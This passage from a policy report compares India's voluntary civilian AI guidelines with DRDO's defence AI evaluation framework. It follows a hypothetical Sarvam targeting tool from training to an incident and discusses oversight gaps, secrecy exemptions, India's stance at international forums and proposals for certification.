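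The Mission's first call for safety proposals led to eight projects. Their subjects include reducing bias, explaining a model's outputs, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). In December 2024 the Mission invited a second round of proposals, on subjects such as deepfake detection, watermarking and stress testing. Stress testing is probably the most relevant to ETAI because it examines how a model behaves in extreme conditions.

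Some of the Mission's computing budget may also help defence. The Mission is building a government-controlled cluster of 3,000 advanced processors for "sovereign and strategic applications". Indian officials often use "strategic" for defence, nuclear and space work, but the guidelines don't say who will use the cluster.

### How each framework works in practice

| | MeitY's guidelines | ETAI |
|---|---|---|
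| Who should act | Anyone developing or deploying AI, and regulators | Developers and evaluators of defence AI |
| When | Voluntary steps during development; complaints and incident reports after release | Throughout the AI pipeline |
| Who checks | Sector regulators and auditors, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute | Evaluators whom DRDO has not publicly identified |
| Who sees the result | The public, through transparency reports; only regulators for sensitive details | Not publicly stated |
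| What follows from failure | Penalties if a law was broken; none for ignoring a voluntary code | Not publicly stated |

The civilian approach depends heavily on learning from mistakes after release. The guidelines ask companies to set up complaint channels in several languages and use the feedback to improve their products. Organisations could also report failures to the incident database without being penalised, and officials would look for patterns. If an app gives thousands of farmers bad advice about pesticides, some will complain, and the developer can correct the app.

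This would work much less well for weapons. The armed forces may rarely use a targeting system in peacetime, and people it wrongly identifies in war have no way to file a complaint. Testing before the system enters service therefore has to catch more of the errors, which makes it more important who ETAI's evaluators are.

### Innovation over Restraint and military reliability

The third sutra favours innovation over restraint, but it seems compatible with DRDO's insistence on reliability. It applies only when all other things are equal, and it asks for innovation to be responsible, so a developer couldn't fairly cite it to justify releasing a system that fails its tests.

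The two positions conflict when the evidence is incomplete. Under the guidelines, regulators should prioritise "real and present harm" and avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. In practice, a new product can usually go on sale unless someone has a good reason to stop it. For a weapon, the developer should first have to show that it is reliable enough to use. ETAI's emphasis on reliability suggests that DRDO agrees, though it has not published a rule requiring this.

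The FREE-AI committee recommended a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off AI errors in finance. Ravindran and colleagues mention this with some sympathy but insist on the rule of law. A bank can reverse a wrongly blocked payment and compensate the customer, whereas the first error of an automatic target recognition system could kill someone.

Still, the contrast depends more on how AI is used than on which ministry is responsible for it. MeitY's civilian guidelines call for human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, and DRDO, the defence research agency, could reasonably put its avalanche forecasts into use while developers are still improving them.

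### Privacy and access to information

The guidelines' treatment of privacy is based mainly on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, which generally requires consent for using personal data and allows fines of up to ₹250 crore. The home ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Act would help prevent unlawful profiling and "AI-based surveillance by both private platforms and state actors".

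That promise is weak for security agencies. Section 17 of the Act lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include the security of the state and public order. An exempted body would not have to meet the Act's requirements on consent, deletion or even data security. Section 17 also exempts some research if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. DRDO might be able to train a face-recognition model under that provision, but the provision would not cover using the model to stop someone at a gate.

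If the government exempted DRDO or the armed forces, ETAI's privacy principle would matter more than its last place in the list suggests. People would still have their constitutional right to privacy, but ETAI's unpublished text might be the only detailed privacy standard that applied to the system.

They would struggle to obtain that text through a records request. The Right to Information Act 2005 lets citizens request records from public bodies, but section 24 exempts listed intelligence and security organisations, including DRDO. The exemption also covers information that these organisations give to the central government, so a request to the Ministry of Defence for DRDO's text would probably fail too. It does not cover information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The Army, Navy and Air Force are not listed, but section 8 allows them to withhold information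 whose disclosure would harm national security. DRDO could still publish ETAI voluntarily.

Civilian AI is easier to examine than defence AI, but sometimes only slightly. The Act does not generally cover private companies, and the guidelines let them share sensitive findings with regulators in confidence. The guidelines also propose that CERT-In, the cyber-incident agency, monitor weaknesses in AI systems, but the government has added CERT-In to the list of exempt organisations. The Border Security Force is also on that list, so a citizen would find it hard to get the test results for a border camera whichever ministry ran it.

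### Self-regulation and the pressure for a law

Amber Sinha, a technology policy researcher, has criticised the guidelines as amounting to industry self-regulation. In a December 2025 statement, the government said the guidelines are risk-based and "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). It added that sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement.

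The government is right that the guidelines are not purely voluntary. They recommend compulsory complaint procedures, and banks and stockbrokers already answer to regulators with real powers. But "do not allow" is too strong for a document that has no legal force and came out before India had a classification of high-risk systems. Only another law or regulator can stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. The government acknowledged in its February 2026 summary that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is unclear how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users. Sinha's description seems fair for industries without a strong regulator, but less so for finance. Gowri identified a similar weakness in defence AI.

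Parts of the government wanted firmer rules. The home ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that India needed mandatory guidelines and new regulatory frameworks for safe and ethical AI. In its March 2026 report, the committee urged the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, along with age restrictions on some platforms. It was mainly worried about fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, especially those aimed at women and children. It also hoped parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, the planned replacement for the Information Technology Act.

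The committee asked for much less on defence. It called on the Ministry of Defence to report on how it would deal with the problems of autonomous weapons, and its recommendations did not mention ETAI. A law shaped by these proposals could add statutory penalties to civilian AI rules while leaving ETAI unchanged.

Civilian policy has since moved slowly towards legislation. Aryan reported that in April 2026 the new Governance and Economic Group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

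## The Sarvam agreement, where civilian and military AI rules meet

On 27 October 2026 Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds large language models, announced a five-year agreement to supply AI to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Sarvam had trained its main models on computers provided under the IndiaAI Mission. The same software can therefore start under MeitY's civilian guidelines and later, at least in principle, come under ETAI.

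### What Sarvam agreed to build

Sarvam signed a memorandum of understanding with HQ IDS. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) reports that it runs for five years, and Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) describes an umbrella framework for several separate projects.

Sarvam will design, develop and deploy applications for operations, training and decision support, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The services will share the same foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to specific tasks. A Navy project could then use lessons from an Army one. The focus areas include target acquisition and combining data across the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the sequence from detecting something to firing at it. Humans are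 to oversee operational decisions.

Business Standard also mentions a planned "AI fabric" connecting elements of India's defence capabilities, which could mean anything from a shared database to a network linking sensors with weapons. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support. These areas sound milder, but "AI applications" could still include target acquisition.

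None of this coverage mentions ETAI, MeitY's guidelines, or how the software will be tested. HQ IDS and Sarvam don't appear to have published the memorandum, so its text may mention ETAI even though the announcement apparently did not. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and leaves enforceable terms to later contracts, so HQ IDS or the services could still require an ETAI assessment in each project's contract.

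### Support from the IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission chose Sarvam as one of 12 organisations to build Indian foundation models. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts government support at ₹246.72 crore in money and computing. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives a much smaller subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards a project cost of ₹246.71 crore. Sarvam also received 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors, the largest single allocation.

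The two figures are probably compatible. The smaller one is 40% of the project cost, which was the Mission's original subsidy rate. The government later offered to cover the full computing cost for companies building foundation models. The briefing's figure may reflect that later rate, or it may be the whole cost counted as support. Even the smaller figure is nearly five times the Mission's safety budget.

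*Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that Sarvam AI trained both models from scratch in India on the Mission's computers. The company then released them as open source. It will use Sarvam 105B, among other models, for the armed forces, so a civilian subsidy has indirectly helped pay for military AI.

The Free Press Journal reported that the government may also take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for the support. The government would then be Sarvam's funder, part-owner and military customer, and it also includes DRDO, which wrote ETAI. An evaluator who wanted to fail a Sarvam product could face pressure from several sources.

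### The HQ IDS policy paper

HQ IDS set out its own approach in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a policy paper on adopting AI across the three services. The paper does not appear to be public. Pubby (2026) describes what seems to be the same policy in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, a report for The Economic Times. According to Pubby, the policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analytics. HQ IDS also wants "meaningful human oversight" and close collaboration with industry and universities. The Sarvam agreement now provides such collaboration.

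It is unclear how that oversight fits with autonomous weapons. On a strict reading, a person must approve every attack, so the weapon isn't really autonomous. On a looser reading, a commander decides where, when and against what kind of target the weapon may operate, then watches it and can call it off. A drone that hunts for radars inside a marked area for an hour would meet the looser standard. HQ IDS wants autonomous weapons, so it probably means something like the looser reading.

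The Sarvam terms leave it similarly unclear what counts as an operational decision. Suppose software scans 40 vehicles and shows an officer the three it ranks as most suspicious. The officer decides whether to strike, but the software's ranking has in effect determined which 37 vehicles get no attention. If the officer has only seconds to respond, approval may also become a formality.

The policy seems to go further than the defence ministry's evidence to parliament in 2025, which favoured systems that only make recommendations. The difference may be because HQ IDS sees autonomous weapons as a longer-term goal, or because the two parts of the ministry disagree.

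At least one senior officer has asked for firmer limits. In February 2026, Lieutenant General Singhal told the AI Impact Summit that India must institutionalise human control "not as a slogan, but as law", according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. Singhal wanted the forces to define which functions AI may assist with, which it may make recommendations on, and which must always be left to humans. Such a list would settle much of the uncertainty about what counts as "meaningful" oversight.

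Bose, a research intern at the consultancy Security Risks Asia, credits the policy paper with emphasising transparency, human oversight and accountability, the last of which ETAI's principles omit. Bose found few details on timelines, budgets or ways to measure progress, and wanted more on adversarial attacks, which DRDO treats as a central concern. The two military documents could therefore complement each other, but Bose mentions no link between them, or with civilian policy, in the short review.

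HQ IDS's earlier, undated *Primer on AI for Armed Forces* does refer to civilian AI policy, opening with the 2018 budget speech that gave NITI Aayog its mandate on AI. It also has a section on developing lethal AI-enabled systems, so the joint staff's interest in them predates the new policy.

### Following one model from training to an incident

Suppose the Army asks Sarvam to adapt Sarvam 105B to read drone reports, intercepted messages and patrol logs, then suggest which vehicles in a valley are hostile. This hypothetical project fits the agreement's focus areas and helps show the gaps between the documents.

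| Step | Most relevant document | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Training | MeitY's 2025 guidelines | No, they are voluntary |
| Adaptation | ETAI | Only if a contract or order requires it |
| Testing | ETAI and DRDO's validation guidelines | Only if a contract or acceptance trial requires them |
| Deployment | HQ IDS policy | Perhaps on the services; its legal status is not public |
| Incident | None that clearly applies | Military inquiries would follow their own rules |

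**Training.** Sarvam trained the model for general use, so the civilian guidelines fit best. Under them, developers should consider risks such as poisoned data and discrimination, but Sarvam would face no penalty for doing this badly. MeitY released the guidelines in November 2025 and Sarvam launched the model in February 2026, so the company had probably made many of its important choices before the guidelines came out. The Mission could have attached binding conditions to its subsidy, but it is unclear whether it did.

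ETAI is meant to cover the whole AI pipeline, including training, but training is over by the time the Army becomes involved. An evaluator looking for poisoned data would need Sarvam's records of what data it collected and how it filtered that data. Open release also gives an enemy a head start, because anyone can download the model and search for inputs that make it fail. Some of those inputs may still work on the military version.

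In the adaptation stage, the work moves to Chanakya, the firewalled defence division that Sarvam launched in March 2026. Business Today (2026) reported that Chanakya's system can analyse text and images and run tasks autonomously on networks isolated from the internet. Sarvam calls it "dual use", meaning both businesses and the armed forces can use it. Engineers might train the model further on classified reports, which would make ETAI the more suitable framework.

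DRDO can order its own laboratories to follow ETAI, but that order wouldn't apply to Sarvam, a private company whose agreement is with HQ IDS. The civilian guidelines don't exempt defence work, so they arguably still cover Chanakya, but a public transparency report on a classified targeting tool is unrealistic.

**Testing.** Evaluators would need to measure how often the tool misidentifies a farmer's lorry as a military one, and check whether false radio messages cause it to make errors. ETAI and DRDO's guidelines on verification and validation are the obvious documents to use. Singhal argued at the summit that the forces should treat AI-enabled systems as weapon systems and test them accordingly. That standard would be sensible here because an officer may order a strike based on the tool's output, even though the tool itself fires nothing. MeitY's AI Safety Institute could test the original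 model, but it has no published role in testing the military version.

Once the tool is deployed, the HQ IDS policy calls for human oversight, and the law of armed conflict binds the forces whatever software they use. These obligations fall on the state and its commanders, and don't cover how Sarvam should design a screen that helps a tired officer notice a doubtful match.

If the tool flags a civilian convoy and the Army strikes it, no published AI document clearly explains who must investigate the software. MeitY's planned incident database may not cover India's own military failures, and DRDO has not publicly described an ETAI procedure for them. *Defence Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Ikigai Law, reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether an AI-assisted targeting system had contributed to a strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed over 100 people.

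An investigation might also find a fault in the original model, which civilian companies use too. The Army would have good reason to keep the details secret, but those companies would need a warning. A bank could also discover a flaw that matters to the Army, and a copy on an isolated network would not receive the fix automatically. Neither the civilian nor the military side has published a way to pass on such warnings.

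### Foreign models and shared testing

DRDO's Chandrika Kaushik argued in February 2026 that India should not depend on foreign AI models for defence. A dispute in the United States soon strengthened that argument. According to Ikigai Law, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for all lawful purposes. The US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. A judge later temporarily blocked the label, finding that it was probably retaliation.

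If the American government can lose access to an American company's model, a foreign army would be in an even weaker position. Ikigai Law suggests that India is less likely to be refused access because the state funds the models, helps to develop them and is their main user. But a supplier that relies this heavily on the state may find it hard to object to a dangerous use, which makes independent checks more important.

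Building models in India still leaves some dependence on foreign suppliers, since Sarvam's processors came from Nvidia. It also doesn't make the models reliable. An Indian model can misread an intercepted message as easily as a foreign one, though training on Indian languages and local data may help with some tasks.

The civilian and military sides already share some technical work. Defence standards adopt civilian Indian Standards, so the defence ministry could take up the Bureau of Indian Standards' work on neural network robustness in the same way. STQC, a testing and certification body under MeitY, tests drones for the Army. This arrangement could be a starting point for joint testing of AI, although testing a drone's electronics or communications is very different from testing how a learned model chooses targets.

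### India's positions abroad

In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles at the summit, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 endorsements later that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists 45 countries, including Pakistan but not India, the United States, China or Russia.

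India doesn't appear to have publicly explained its absence. It probably doesn't object to human responsibility, because it told the UN that human judgement and oversight are essential. Its UN submission suggests other concerns. India wants rules on how armed forces use AI, but not restrictions on the technology itself or its components, partly because such restrictions could also cut off civilian users in poorer countries. It says any rules should respect national jurisdiction and capacities. India also supports the view that AI could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law.

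In its working paper *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, India's government committed to dealing with the legal and ethical questions within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This choice of forum may also matter because the treaty's members work by consensus, so any member, including India, could block a rule it disliked.

Security may also be a reason. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries don't. India could reasonably have that worry about China. The worry is less convincing as an explanation when applied to Pakistan, which endorsed the declaration, although the declaration is political and would be hard to enforce on anyone.

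On 21 October 2026, six days before the Sarvam announcement, the Indian member of parliament Kamaljeet Sehrawat told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that India "has developed" its framework for evaluating AI in defence, a change from the earlier wording "is developing". Sehrawat listed reliability, safety and transparency among its principles, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Sehrawat also said India had co-sponsored the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June.

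Writing in May 2026 for CLAWS, a land warfare think tank in New Delhi, Amita Pilania called India's stance on autonomous weapons ambiguous and urged the government to define a doctrine and set internal red lines before the technology outpaces accountability. India could give commanders and suppliers definite limits to follow while keeping those limits classified. That would preserve some of the value of ambiguity, which leaves room to negotiate and keeps adversaries guessing.

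Pilania rates ETAI more highly, describing it as notably ahead of equivalent arrangements in the United States and China. That is hard to accept without a public text of ETAI. The US Department of Defense publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can at least read its requirements for testing and senior review.

### Proposals to close the gap

The law firm JSA has proposed a regulator for defence AI. For the vehicle-spotting tool, a regulator could decide which framework applied, demand Sarvam's training records and investigate after an incident. It could also stop projects, a power that ETAI seems to lack. The main difficulty is independence, because a regulator inside the defence ministry might hesitate to block a system that the services wanted urgently, while one outside it would need access to secrets and scarce specialists. A new approval stage could also delay harmless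 software, so the regulator's powers should probably be limited to systems that influence the use of force.

Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, another law firm, favours benchmarks specific to defence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. One for the Army might contain drone footage from Ladakh in winter, or radio messages that mix languages. HQ IDS could use it to compare Sarvam's tool with a rival's and to check whether an update had made the tool worse. The forces would first have to collect and label the data, which the ministry says is scarce and fragmented. They would also have to hide the test cases from developers, who could otherwise tune their models to them.

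The United Service Institution of India (USI), a military think tank, has suggested joint civil-military certification for aviation. The idea is attractive because both sides already have experienced certifiers, and a drone may use much the same navigation software whether it carries medicines or ammunition. Sharing evidence could avoid duplicate tests. But a civilian regulator puts the safety of passengers and people on the ground first, while a commander may accept a serious risk of losing an aircraft. Existing software standards are also poorly suited to learned models, and joint aviation certification would do little for a language model on an Army computer.

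Pilania's suggestion in the CLAWS article to turn ETAI into a working certification mechanism is probably the quickest to try. HQ IDS could make a certificate a condition of each Sarvam project without waiting for a new law or regulator. DRDO would have to settle the risk grades and name the evaluators, and Sarvam would need to see the criteria, even if the public could not. Officers might trust a certified tool too much, so the certificate should state the conditions in which evaluators tested the tool and lapse when Sarvam changes the model substantially.
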